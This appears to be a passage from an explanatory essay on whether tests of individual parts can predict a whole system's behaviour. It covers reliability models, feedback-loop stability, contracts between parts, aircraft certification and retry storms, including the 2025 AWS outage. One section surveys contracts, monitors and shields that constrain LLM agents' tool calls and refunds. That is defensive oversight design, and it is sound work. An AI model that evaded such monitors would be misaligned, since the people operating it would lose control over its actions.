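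If program X calls program Y and needs its answer, tests of X already include Y's failures, so multiplying the two rates counts Y's failures twice. Hamlet and colleagues avoid this by treating the code before the call and the code after it as separate parts. They also treat glue logic, the code that joins the parts, as parts that need their own analysis. If A is faulty, a profile for B calculated from A's outputs may also be wrong. In the thesis *Probabilistic Program Analysis for Software Component Reliability*, Mason concludes that the commonly proposed ways of combining software reliabilities are inadequate because their models differ from real software systems.

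GlobalSpec's *Component-Based Software Development* gives four steps for the simplest experiment that could test the theory:

1. Test each of two parts alone, on each of its input ranges.
2. Calculate how the two should perform in sequence, running the first part to find out what it sends to the second.
3. Connect the parts and measure how they actually perform, on the same ranges.
4. Compare the calculated figures with the measured ones.

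A disagreement could mean that a part behaves differently at different points within one range, as B might above 100. Hamlet and colleagues expected early experiments to disagree with the theory and show where it needed correction. They report that a preliminary experiment on grep, a Unix program that searches text, improved their understanding of glue logic. They call its results promising but give no figures, so this is weak evidence that the method predicts real systems well.

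The method may also save little work. Hamlet and colleagues admit that a tool for calculating profiles would do almost all the work of running a small random test of the whole system, and suggest that it might as well check the final outputs too. Data sheets are more useful at the design stage, when an engineer wants to compare possible parts before building anything.

### Enough tests for the parts, too few for the whole

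Developers often judge their tests by coverage instead of success rates. They might stop once the tests have run every branch of a program, meaning both outcomes of every "if". In *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, Weyuker (1986) calls such a rule an adequacy criterion and proposes axioms that these criteria should satisfy, including two that relate a program's parts to the whole.

The antidecomposition axiom requires that an adequate test of a whole program does not always amount to an adequate test of each part. Weyuker's example is a sorting routine that only ever receives sorted data, as in this program:

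```
input n
make the list 1, 2, 3, ..., n
sort the list
output the list
```

A sorting routine that did nothing would pass every possible test of this program, but it would fail on its first unsorted list if someone copied it into another program. A part's good record in one system is therefore limited evidence of how well it will work in another.

Conversely, the anticomposition axiom requires that there be programs P and Q for which some tests are adequate for P, and the outputs P produces from them are adequate for testing Q, but the same tests are not adequate for P followed by Q. Weyuker argues that rejecting this would amount to saying that testing can stop once the smallest modules have passed, with no tests of how they fit together. In her example, P sets x to 0 if it is less than 11 and to 1 otherwise. Q then leaves 0 as 0 and sets anything else to 1. The inputs 10 and 11 exercise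 both routes through P, and their outputs exercise both routes through Q. The joined program nominally has four routes, and these tests follow only two.

The example is a little unfair to testing by parts, because no input can ever follow the other two routes, so no fault could hide there. A shop's checkout program can do real damage in the same way:

```
P: if the customer is a member, take 50 euros off
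Q: if the customer has a coupon, take 60 euros off
```

Suppose the order costs 100 euros. A tester tries a member without a coupon, who pays 50 euros, and a non-member with a coupon, who pays 40. These two tests exercise both routes through each part, and every result is correct. But a member with a coupon pays minus 10 euros, even though the program is deterministic and has no loop, and each part meets its own requirement.

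Coverage carries over from the parts to the whole under some criteria but not others. Weyuker notes that anticomposition fails for branch coverage, because tests that run every branch of P and every branch of Q also run every branch of the two together. But the tester's two orders cover every branch of the shop's checkout program and still miss the fault.

Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, agrees that both axioms are true but doubts that they are very useful. They state only that bad cases exist, not that they are typical, and they assume complete coverage, which testers rarely achieve. He proposes judging a part's tests against the inputs that a particular program can send to it. For example, a tester may cover a line of the part using an input that the program never sends, and leave the inputs it does send untested. Tests that are adequate for a part in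 general can therefore be inadequate for the part in that program, and vice versa.

Weyuker rejects judging tests by expected use, because features that nobody was going to use "have a way of becoming used". The disagreement with Rosenblum matters less than it seems, because someone deciding whether one system will work needs Rosenblum's version, while someone selling a part to strangers needs Weyuker's. Results from Rosenblum's version do become outdated more easily, since a change to an earlier part can alter what the tested part receives.

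### Safe parts that are unsafe together

The checkout program fails because two acceptable actions add up to an unacceptable one. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general result about such cases. Spera represents a system as a set of capabilities, along with rules stating which capabilities together make others available. Some capabilities are forbidden, and a part is safe if nothing forbidden becomes available from what it has. The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule:

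```
u₁ and u₂ together → f   (forbidden)
```

A part with only u₁ can't reach f, and neither can a part with only u₂, but a system that contains both parts can. For example, one program might be able to read customers' medical records but not send anything outside the company, while another can email anyone but can't read the records. If the first passes its results to the second, the system can leak the records. This can happen without a loop, since the only arrow runs from the first program to the second, and even when both programs are deterministic.

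Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon was already known in logic and in computer security, where people have studied for decades how an attacker can combine permissions. Spera claims novelty for the formal treatment of AI systems made of several tools or agents. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 task records from two public collections contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. That figure includes harmless steps, such as issuing an itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel booking, so it does not measure how often safe parts make a dangerous system. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and the paper lists a provisional patent on its methods.

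Spera concludes that checking parts one at a time can't formally guarantee that the whole is safe, however carefully people design the parts. This is right if each part is checked only for whether it can reach something forbidden. But the paper also describes a method that uses a full list of what each part can do. The tester combines these lists, then adds any capability whose prerequisites are all on the combined list, repeating this until nothing new appears. If the forbidden capability is not on the final list, the system is safe under the stated rules. A computer can do this quickly even for a large system.

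So an engineer can reach the right answer here from facts about the parts, as long as the tests record what each part can do and not just whether it is safe alone. The difficulty is writing down the rules. If nobody thinks of the rule that joins record reading and email, the calculation will wrongly show that the system is safe. Checking parts in pairs can also miss a forbidden result, because it may need three capabilities, just as it took three appliances to trip the breaker.

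### What must hold besides determinism and no feedback

These cases show that the first half of the claim is false if "combining the results correctly" means only multiplying or adding up pass rates. For results from the parts to suffice, four more conditions have to hold:

- Each part behaves in the system as it did in its test. Testers need to look for shared power, shared storage and anything else that differs between the test bench and the real installation, and to treat the code that joins the parts as a part too.
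- The tests represent what each part will receive from the others. For a success rate, this includes how often each kind of input occurs.
- The calculation allows for failures that happen together. In a chain, engineers can use the sum of the failure rates. For a backup, they need evidence about whether the parts fail on the same occasions, and separate tests cannot supply it.
- If every part meets its requirements, the whole system does what people want. Engineers can check this on paper by assuming that each part does exactly what its requirement states and looking for an unacceptable result. For the checkout program, adding the two discounts is enough to find one.

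The last condition is the hardest to replace with more testing of parts, as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander showed.

None of the four conditions requires determinism. The exact product and the sum limit also apply to the language model that sorts letters, provided that testers run enough letters through it to estimate its failure rate. A deterministic part that handles an input correctly once will do so every time it starts in the same state, but this does not help testers choose which inputs to try.

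A team that can't be sure the four conditions hold can still connect the parts and test them together. This is relatively easy without feedback, because the system's outputs don't affect later inputs. A shop could run last month's orders, including the one from the customer who was owed 10 euros, through its new checkout program and get the same results as if the customers were placing them again.

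## When a loop can still be judged from its parts

Success rates measured on fixed inputs can be misleading for parts that run in a loop. For some loops, engineers can still predict how the whole system will behave by testing its parts, usually by measuring something other than a success rate and combining the results differently.

### Repetition without feedback

A program that repeats a step has a loop in its flow of control, but this need not be a feedback loop. Suppose a shop's website runs the same step each time a customer adds an item to a basket. The step works 99% of the time, and after each item the customer adds another with probability 0.8. One failure spoils the order. If each use of the step succeeds or fails independently of the others, the success rate R for a whole order satisfies

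```
R = 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.8 × R
```

The first term covers orders in which the step works and the customer stops. The second covers orders in which the step works and the customer continues, which puts the order back where it started. Solving for R gives 0.198/0.208, or about 0.952.

Cheung (1980), in *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, extended this kind of calculation to programs with many modules. The analyst needs each module's success rate Rᵢ and the probability Pᵢⱼ that module j runs after module i. As Wang, Pan and Chen explain in *Architecture-Based Software Reliability Modeling*, the products RᵢPᵢⱼ form a matrix M. If the program starts at module 1 and ends at module k, its success rate is

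```
R = Rₖ × (the entry in row 1, column k of (I − M)⁻¹)
```

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + M + M² + ..., and each further power of M adds the routes that are one step longer. Goševa-Popstojanova, Trivedi and Mathur (2000), in *How Different Architecture Based Software Reliability Models Are Related?*, describe the result as a sum over all routes through the program, including the infinitely many that a loop creates.

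It is easy to underestimate how often a loop will use a part. In an example from the blog post *Markov-based Reliability Models. Part 2* (2012), module 1 repeats half the time, leads to module 2 in 20% of cases and to module 3 in 30%. The probability that module 2 will run at some point in the program is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, because every repeat of module 1 gives it another chance. The post gives this probability as 0.2, which is correct only for a single run of module 1.

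Cheung's model assumes that the next step depends only on the current module and that failures are independent. If the basket step is deterministic and fails on every item for the 1% of customers with an unusual character in their names, 99% of orders succeed, which is better than the model predicts. The model can also predict too high a success rate. Suppose the step recalculates the discounts on the whole basket and fails on 1% of first items, 2% of second items, 3% of third items and so on. About 83% of orders then succeed. This version does contain feedback, because each longer basket is an input to the next use of the step. A tester who always started with an empty basket would still measure a 99% success rate for the step.

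Even then, the parts can sometimes provide enough information. Hamlet and colleagues suggest following the operational profile around the loop. The designer calculates the mix of inputs that comes out of one trip, sets aside the share that leaves the loop, and repeats the calculation for the rest until little remains. For the basket, about 1% of orders would remain after 20 trips. The designer would need the step's failure rate for baskets of each length. Wang and colleagues extended Cheung's model to programs with parallel and backup parts. Their evidence is encouraging but limited to one industrial financial system, for which they report that the model's prediction came close to the observed reliability.

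### Gain and delay

Many loops have quantities that grow or shrink rather than separate successes and failures to count. Suppose a microphone picks up a cough. An amplifier and loudspeaker make the sound 1.5 times as strong, and the room returns 0.8 of it to the microphone. Each trip around the loop multiplies the cough's strength by the loop gain, 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. After 20 trips the cough is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as strong, unless the loudspeaker reaches its limit first. The sound grows this way even though the amplifier meets its specifications and the room is ordinary.

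If someone turns the amplifier down to 1.1, the loop gain falls to 0.88, and less than 8% of the cough remains after 20 trips. Each trip around the loop now makes a sound quieter, even though the amplifier still makes it louder. A steady disturbance can still build up. If a hum of strength 1 enters on every trip, its total strength approaches 1 + 0.88 + 0.88² + ..., which is 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3.

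Delay can also make a loop fail. Suppose a program controls the temperature of a water tank, and x(t) is the number of degrees above the target at step t. At each step, the program removes exactly as many degrees as its sensor reports, but the reading is d steps old:

```
x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t−d)
```

If the tank has been one degree too warm for a while when the program starts, its temperature changes as follows:

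| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d = 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d = 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −4 | −7 |

The tank's temperature settles at once if the sensor reading is current. If the reading is one step old, the temperature swings forever, and if it is two steps old, the swings grow about 3.5-fold every nine steps. The program subtracts correctly and the sensor measures the temperature accurately in all three cases, but in the last two the readings arrive late.

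Nothing in this example is random, so repeating a test of either part would give the same result. A deterministic system can therefore fail because of its loop even though every part does what its makers intended. But an engineer who knows the delay can predict the failure without building the tank, by doing the arithmetic in the table. The same arithmetic leads to a remedy, which is for the program to remove only half the reported error at each step. The swings then die out even when d = 2.

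### Conditions that guarantee a stable loop

Engineers could already judge simple loops by how much they amplify and delay signals. *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems* (Zames, 1966) extended this idea to parts that change over time or respond out of proportion to their input. Zames looked for conditions that engineers could check with the loop open and that would guarantee bounded behavior once it was closed.

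One such condition is the small-gain theorem. Choose a measure of a signal's size, such as its energy, and write the size of u as ‖u‖. A part has gain γ if its output is never more than γ times the size of its input. Suppose that part 1 receives a disturbance d₁ plus the output of part 2, and part 2 receives a disturbance d₂ plus the output of part 1. Their total inputs, u₁ and u₂, then satisfy

```
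‖u₁‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖u₂‖
‖u₂‖ ≤ ‖d₂‖ + γ₁‖u₁‖
```

Substituting the second line into the first gives

```
‖u₁‖ ≤ (‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖d₂‖) / (1 − γ₁γ₂)
```

provided that γ₁γ₂ is less than 1. So if the gains multiply to less than 1, limited disturbances can cause only limited signals. In the version that Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) give in *Input–Output Stability*, the loop must also be well defined, meaning that some set of signals satisfies all the connections at once. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that does without this assumption.

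Engineers can measure the gain of a linear part, one whose response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each. They feed it sine waves of different frequencies and take the largest ratio of output to input. For other parts, testing alone cannot establish the gain. If the output in one test is 1.5 times the input, the gain is at least 1.5, but another input might produce a higher ratio. The small-gain theorem requires an upper limit on the gain, which has to come from knowledge of how the part works. Such limits exist for some AI components. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a limit on how much a neural network's output can change for a given change in its input, and applies a version of the theorem to a loop containing the network.

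Passivity is a condition that can hold even when gains are large. A part is passive if, over any period, it gives out no more energy than it has taken in. In an electrical part, the energy taken in is voltage times current, added up over time. For other signals, engineers use the product of input and output in the same way. If both parts in a suitable loop are passive, neither can keep adding energy to a disturbance. Teel and colleagues require at least one part to meet a stricter version of the condition, in which it also absorbs some energy. They also reverse the sign of one part's output to make the loop corrective.

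For example, suppose part 1 multiplies its input by 10 and part 2 multiplies its input by −10, both without delay. The small-gain theorem doesn't apply, because the gains multiply to 100. But both parts meet the passivity condition, and the loop is stable. If a disturbance d enters part 1, that part's total input is u = d − 100u, so u = d/101, and the loop almost cancels the disturbance. If the signal took one step to go around, each trip would multiply it by −100, and it would grow. A delay is not passive, so the engineer must count it as a part and check it too.

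Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The water tank with a fresh sensor settles in one step, even though the tank has no finite gain, since a small steady inflow of heat would warm it without limit. Teel and colleagues note that a loop can be stable even if neither part is stable alone, and unstable even if both are. A broom standing on end falls over on its own, but a person can balance it on one hand, so someone who tested the broom alone could reject a part that works in its loop.

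The small-gain condition becomes necessary when the engineer knows only a limit on one part's gain and wants the loop to work with every part within that limit. If the limits multiply to more than 1, some permitted part may respond with timing that stops the loop from working. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves a result of this kind for broad classes of systems. Knowing the parts' timing as well as their gain helps. *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) uses both, so a loop may pass on its timing at frequencies where its gain is too large.

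### Contracts between parts that rely on each other

Programs often exchange instructions and records, for which gain means little. Their designers can use contracts instead. A contract states what a part guarantees, provided that its surroundings meet certain assumptions. The slides in Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), from a maker of aircraft electronics, give these contracts for a small system:

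| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Part A | Input below 20 | Output below twice the input |
| Part B | Input below 20 | Output below the input plus 15 |
| Part C | Nothing | Output equal to the sum of its two inputs |
| Whole system | Input below 10 | Output below 50 |

Suppose all the numbers are whole, A passes its output to B, and C adds the outputs of A and B. The system's input is at most 9, so A's output is at most 17. This meets B's assumption, so B's output is at most 31. C's output is therefore at most 48, as the system's contract requires. If the parts could also exchange fractions, the total could come close to 55, and the argument would fail.

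In a loop, each part may rely on the other. Showing that A is correct if B is, and that B is correct if A is, does not prove that both are correct. For example, if two people each promise to pay once the other has paid, both can keep their promises without ever paying.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two processes to show when this reasoning works. Process C repeatedly copies the number that process D displays, and D copies C's. Both start at 0. Each process's contract is to always display 0 if the other does, and together they do always display 0. The reasoning fails if the contract is instead to eventually display 1 if the other does. Each process still meets its contract, because it would copy a 1 if the other displayed one, but both display 0 forever.

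The difference is that "always 0" can only fail at a particular moment. For either number to change, one process would have to change first, and it would break its guarantee while the other was still keeping its own. This allows a proof by induction over time:

1. Both guarantees hold at the start.
2. If both have held up to step n, each process's assumption has also held up to step n, so each keeps its guarantee at step n + 1.
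3. Both guarantees therefore hold at every step.

Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, used pairs of assertions to prove facts about processes that communicate by messages. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, credit them with an early rule of this kind and prove that circular reasoning can be valid as long as the assumptions are safety properties. In computer science, a safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, whether or not the bad thing could hurt anyone. The guarantees may also include liveness properties, which are statements that something good eventually happens.

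If a contract says only "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", a part can break its guarantee first and still satisfy the contract when its surroundings later break the assumption. In their later paper, Abadi and Lamport therefore require the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption.

They also give a loop in which two processes find the greatest common divisor of the numbers a and b. The first subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the second subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. Starting from a = 12 and b = 18, the second process reduces b to 6, the first reduces a to 6, and both stop because the numbers are equal. If the first process is changed to copy b and subtract the copy a moment later, it is unreliable by itself, because b could change in between. It is correct if b stays the same whenever a is larger, and the second process guarantees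 this because it changes b only when b is larger. If the second process also starts using copies, each process depends on the other not to change the copied number before the subtraction, and induction shows that both are correct.

Testers can choose inputs that meet a contract's assumption and look for outputs that break its guarantee. Passing such tests is weaker than a proof, because the induction works only if the guarantee holds at every step. If each of two parts meets its guarantee with probability 99.9% at each step, given that nothing has gone wrong so far, the probability that both do so for 100 steps is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

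It can take a lot of work to write assumptions that are strong enough to be useful but weak enough for the other parts to meet. In *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, Lamport questions when splitting up a proof is worth the trouble.

### Certifying aircraft software one function at a time

Regulators certify an aircraft as a whole, even when a supplier has already provided the same software for another model. In *Modular Certification*, a report for NASA, Rushby (2001) asked whether suppliers could instead certify parts separately and let the aircraft's maker combine the arguments.

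Rushby first answers that this is not feasible for parts in general. Concorde's tires carried the aircraft's weight, gripped the runway and passed heat into the wheel bay, and designers could derive requirements for the tires from these usual connections. But a disintegrating tire could also puncture a fuel tank in the wing, which no description of the usual connections would have included. On an aircraft with its tanks elsewhere, the same tire might not pose this hazard.

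Rushby therefore limits the proposal to software functions that share computers on a given aircraft, such as the programs controlling an engine and its thrust reverser. The computers must first partition the functions, which means keeping them apart so that a faulty program can't overwrite another's memory or use up its processing time. A faulty function can then harm another only by doing its own job badly or sending wrong data. With partitioning in place, each supplier can use a contract that describes what the other functions will do.

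Ordinary contracts describe parts that work, but certification also has to cover what happens when they fail, so Rushby adds contracts for failure. The thrust reverser might normally rely on data from the engine controller, but if the data stops or becomes corrupt, guarantee only that it will do something safe. In the best case, a function stays safe whatever the others do, so its supplier doesn't need to assume anything about them.

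Contracts for failure could still allow a domino effect, in which a fault in one function weakens a second, which then weakens the first even further. To prevent this, Rushby ranks guarantees by level, with 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for worse failures. For example, if a function has internal faults no worse than level 2 and its neighbors provide guarantees of level 2 or better, its supplier must show that the function still provides level 2 or better. This keeps a failure from getting worse as it travels around the loop.

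This approach affects the design as well as the paperwork. It is safer for a function to send its data and carry on than to wait for confirmation that the data has arrived. Rushby warns that a function that waits could wait forever if the receiving function has failed. The receiver, in turn, needs to be designed to cope when recent data is missing.

In his report, Rushby argues for a method but leaves practical trials to later work. He does show that contracts can replace an examination of the whole system only if the aircraft's computers enforce the interfaces and the engineers know what each function will do when neighboring functions fail.

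### Contracts for AI agents

AI agents rarely meet these requirements. To apply the small-gain theorem to the shop's refund agent, an engineer would need a way to measure the size of a message and a limit on how much the agent could magnify a change in it. Adding "not" to a customer's letter is a tiny change by most measures, but it could reverse the agent's decision.

An ordinary program can sometimes supply the missing limit. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, treats a model's error as an external disturbance and uses results showing that the system stays bounded as long as the disturbance does. But the model's errors depend on its inputs, which its earlier outputs may have affected, so the limit must hold in every situation the loop can reach. In a heating system, an ordinary program could ensure this by passing on the model's temperature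 setting only if it lies between 18 and 22 degrees. The survey also covers filters that check a model's commands before they take effect.

Contracts face a different difficulty, because some goals don't translate easily into an interface contract. Mirto and colleagues give the example of "escalate appropriately", which is partial and depends on context. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) makes the similar point that formal methods for software do not transfer directly to agents that follow written instructions and behave partly at random.

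Several recent proposals respond with contracts that cover what a program can check. In *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), a contract lists the material an agent must receive and produce, such as a review log from an agent that reviews code. The log may exist and still be wrong. *Agent Contracts* (2026) covers limits on resources and time, including when one agent delegates work to others. Such limits can make a loop less harmful. For example, allowing the refund agent two attempts per claim instead of ten would cut its chance of getting a bad claim approved from 9.6% to about 2%, if the attempts are independent.

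A contract can also cover the order and content of an agent's tool calls, which are its requests to other programs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that monitors these calls. In one example, the agent assumes that a policy service provides valid authorization, and guarantees that it will issue refunds only within the authorized limit. A monitor can detect the first refund that breaks this guarantee. A requirement that the agent eventually respond is harder to monitor, because the agent may still respond as long as the run continues.

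Some proposals combine contracts but restrict how the parts interact. *Raven* (2026), by the company EverMind AI, proves when a plan made of several agent calls will be reliable. The plan cannot contain a loop, but each call may have loops inside it, so the call's reliability still has to be measured by running that agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) combines proofs about separate modules into commitments that hold for any agent, using isolation to make the proofs apply. The paper leaves shared resources and guarantees between interacting parts to more general methods.

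*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses circular reasoning, in which each agent may assume that the others will meet their obligations while it meets its own. All the obligations are safety properties, and a program called a shield limits the actions each agent can choose. This suits agents that pick from a list of actions whose effects someone has modeled, but an agent that writes letters to customers has no such list.

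Other contracts allow for occasional violations or several acceptable outcomes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* adopts an earlier framework with probabilistic guarantees and measures what happens when several agents with such contracts work together, without assuming that they fail independently. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a contract specifies a class of acceptable results, including a justified refusal or a referral to a person, and a procedure for grading the agent's whole run. Such a contract defines what testers should look for, but they still have to close the loop to get whole runs to grade.

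The shop can still guarantee some things about its refund agent without predicting what the agent will do. Suppose the payment service keeps its own record of each order and rejects any refund that would bring the total refunded above the price paid. If every refund has to go through this service, and the agent can't alter the record, no lost confirmation or cleverly worded request can make the shop refund more than the customer paid. Engineers can establish this by examining the payment service and the routes to it, without assuming anything about the agent. But the guarantee would also hold if the agent never refunded anyone. To find out whether customers with valid claims get their money, the shop has to test the agent with real or simulated customers.

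## Testing the assembled system with its loops closed

The shop can test its refund agent with real customers or stand-ins, so it first has to choose how much of the loop to make real.

### Ways to test the whole system

| Method | What testers do | What it can reveal | Main costs and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs | Play back inputs from earlier use and check the outputs | Wrong responses to situations that have already come up | Cheap and repeatable, but the loop stays open |
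| Simulation | Connect the system to a program that imitates its surroundings | Swings, errors that build up, failures to recover | Cheap to repeat once it exists, but lacks whatever its builders left out |
| Hardware in the loop | Connect a real device to a simulation of everything around it | Effects of real delays, motors and electronics | Needs special equipment and can't run faster than real time |
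| Fault injection | Cause a fault on purpose, such as a lost reply or a slow server | Whether the system copes and recovers | Covers only faults that someone thought of, and can harm users of a live system |
| Staged live use | Give the system to a few real users, then to more | Reactions that nobody predicted | Real people suffer the failures |

Teams often combine these methods, for example by blocking a payment confirmation while the refund agent deals with a simulated customer.

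A brake manufacturer can use hardware-in-the-loop testing before the car exists. The real brake controller receives wheel speeds from a simulator, which calculates how each braking command slows the car and sends back new wheel speeds many times a second. If the controller responds too slowly, the braking may swing between too hard and too soft, as the water tank's temperature swung when its sensor readings came late. Engineers could miss this problem if they ran the controller's program on a fast office computer instead.

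Some teams run a new version of a program beside the old one, give both the same live inputs and discard the new version's outputs. This protects users, but it is still an open-loop test despite the live inputs, because the new version's outputs don't affect what it receives next.

In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) compare how long several methods take to analyze online services at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A mathematical model gives answers in seconds and a simulation in minutes. An emulation, which runs on real servers but replaces the service's work with waiting, takes hours, and a stress test of the real service takes even longer. Stress-testing every combination of settings is impractical, so they use the faster methods to decide which combinations to test with the slower ones.

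### Failures that outlast their cause

Some feedback loops can keep an online service down long after the trigger, such as a surge of users, has passed. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure.

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. If a client (the program that sent a request) gets no answer within two seconds, it gives up and sends the request again, making up to three attempts in all. Waiting requests join a queue with room for 5,000. A fault then halves the server's capacity for a minute:

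| | New requests per second | Attempts per second | Server capacity | Answers in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 800 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 |
| End of the fault | 800 | 2,400 | 500 | 0 |
| After the fault | 800 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 0 |

Once the server is back to normal, it still needs five seconds to work through a full queue. It works at top speed, but every answer reaches a client that stopped waiting three seconds earlier. Clients therefore make all three attempts for every request, so 3 × 800 = 2,400 attempts arrive each second and keep the queue full.

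Both parts would have looked good in separate tests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of failing, a client that tries three times fails once in a million requests. The server handles 1,000 requests a second, as specified. The system can also get stuck without any randomness.

New requests would have to fall below 1,000/3, or about 333 a second, before the server could catch up. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this limit in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. A system can't get stuck if its normal load is below its normal capacity divided by the largest amplification its loops can cause. Engineers can calculate this limit from facts about the parts, much as they can with loop gain. But staying below it here would leave two thirds of the server idle, and Huang and colleagues note that operators usually choose the riskier range because it is more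 efficient.

The length of the queue also matters. If the queue held at most 1,000 requests, the server would answer every request it accepted within about a second. It could then satisfy up to 1,000 clients a second, more than the 800 who arrive, so the retries would die out.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, describe the underlying faults as "sins of composition". Each part would settle if left alone, but it disturbs another part as it settles. In their model of a retry storm, the server handles 35 requests per step under a normal load of 30. It recovers from one surge of requests, but after another its backlog grows without limit. Operators usually respond to these storms by turning clients away. The researchers prefer to put retries in a separate queue and serve original requests first, which in their analysis can prevent the failure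 without making clients wait longer between attempts.

The same researchers examined an incident at a large gaming company in which the number of active servers kept swinging up and down. A test that looked only for overload could have missed it. This case resembles the water tank more than the retry storm. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, considers the paper by Bronson and colleagues important but thinks it overstates its novelty, because people in control engineering and other fields already knew about such problems.

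Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports to find out how often metastable failures happen. They counted 22 at 11 organizations, 21 of them from public reports. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases, and engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs triggered about 45%. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours. These figures can't show what share of all outages are metastable failures, since companies seldom publish reports on small outages and some of the reports were too vague to classify firmly. Metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade, which is a better indication of their importance.

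### The AWS outage of October 2025

A later AWS outage shows how much of a long disruption can come after engineers have fixed the first fault. It affected the company's Northern Virginia region for about 14 and a half hours on October 19 and 20, 2025. These are the main events, in Pacific time, from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | The address record for DynamoDB, a database, becomes empty |
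| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the record |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the system that manages physical servers |
| 5:28 AM | That system has regained contact with all its servers |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off an automatic response to failed health checks |
| 10:36 AM | Network settings again reach new virtual servers at normal speed |
| 1:50 PM | Customers can start virtual servers normally |
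| 2:20 PM | The disruption ends |

The first fault was in the software that updates DynamoDB's entry in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One program makes plans for what the directory should list, and three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, carry them out. An Enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in place. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked, another applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan with its old one, which the other Enactor then deleted. This emptied the entry and blocked further automatic updates.

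Testing one Enactor alone could not have revealed this fault, which required two Enactors and an unlucky delay. The entry stayed empty because the software had no way to repair it. No loop was making the problem worse, so this was not a metastable failure.

A loop did prolong the recovery. AWS rents out virtual servers that run on its physical ones, and a management system holds a temporary lease on each physical server. Many leases ran out during the first fault because the system needs DynamoDB to renew them. After 2:25 AM it tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished. Each attempt that timed out added another to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says engineers had no established procedure for ending it. They cleared the queues by restarting machines, and the system regained its last lease about three hours after DynamoDB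 recovered.

The management system then released a backlog of network settings for new virtual servers. This delay was not itself a loop, but it contributed to another problem. AWS's health checks test whether machines are working and take those that fail out of service. Some new machines entered service before their network settings arrived, so they alternated between failing and passing checks. The constant changes overloaded the checking system, which delayed its checks and triggered an automatic response that took still more capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this by switching off the automatic response at 9:36 AM. The backlog lasted another hour, so we can't tell from the record whether the health checks would have kept failing without the backlog.

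The disruption continued for nearly 12 hours after AWS repaired the DynamoDB record. AWS had already tested its systems at large scale, and it promised new tests of how server leases recover. It also planned to limit how much capacity failed health checks can remove, and to slow incoming work when a queue grows long. Both changes weaken a feedback loop, and engineers can make them without predicting what will trigger it next.

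### Testing whether a system recovers

A test for metastable failure needs to continue after the disturbance has ended:

1. Run the system at its normal load and record how many requests get a useful answer in time.
2. Apply a trigger, such as extra requests or a slower server, for long enough that retries and other reactions begin.
3. Remove the trigger and return to the normal load.
4. Keep watching, and check whether useful answers return to their earlier level without anyone's help.
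5. Repeat with larger and longer triggers and with a higher normal load, to find where recovery stops.
6. If the system gets stuck, practice getting it out.

Counting all the server's answers in step 4 would be a mistake, because the server in the retry example gives more answers while it is stuck (1,000 a second) than it did before the fault (800 a second).

Isaacs and colleagues ran a test like this on a simulated server that could handle 10 requests a second. A client sent 5 requests a second, waited up to five seconds for each answer and retried up to five times. After five minutes they raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5 and watched for half an hour. The server recovered when its queue could hold 35 requests, but did not recover when it could hold 150. As in the retry example, this is because the server needs 15 seconds to clear 150 requests,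 which is longer than the client waits, but only 3.5 seconds to clear 35.

The mathematical model had already predicted both results, which supports calculating a loop's behavior from its parts, at least for a simple service. An emulation on real servers also got stuck, but retries made up a 20% larger share of requests than in the simulation, and the researchers had not yet found out why. They report that operators give the most weight to a stress test of the real system. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) also uses modeling to study which queue sizes, request rates and retry rules make such failures possible.

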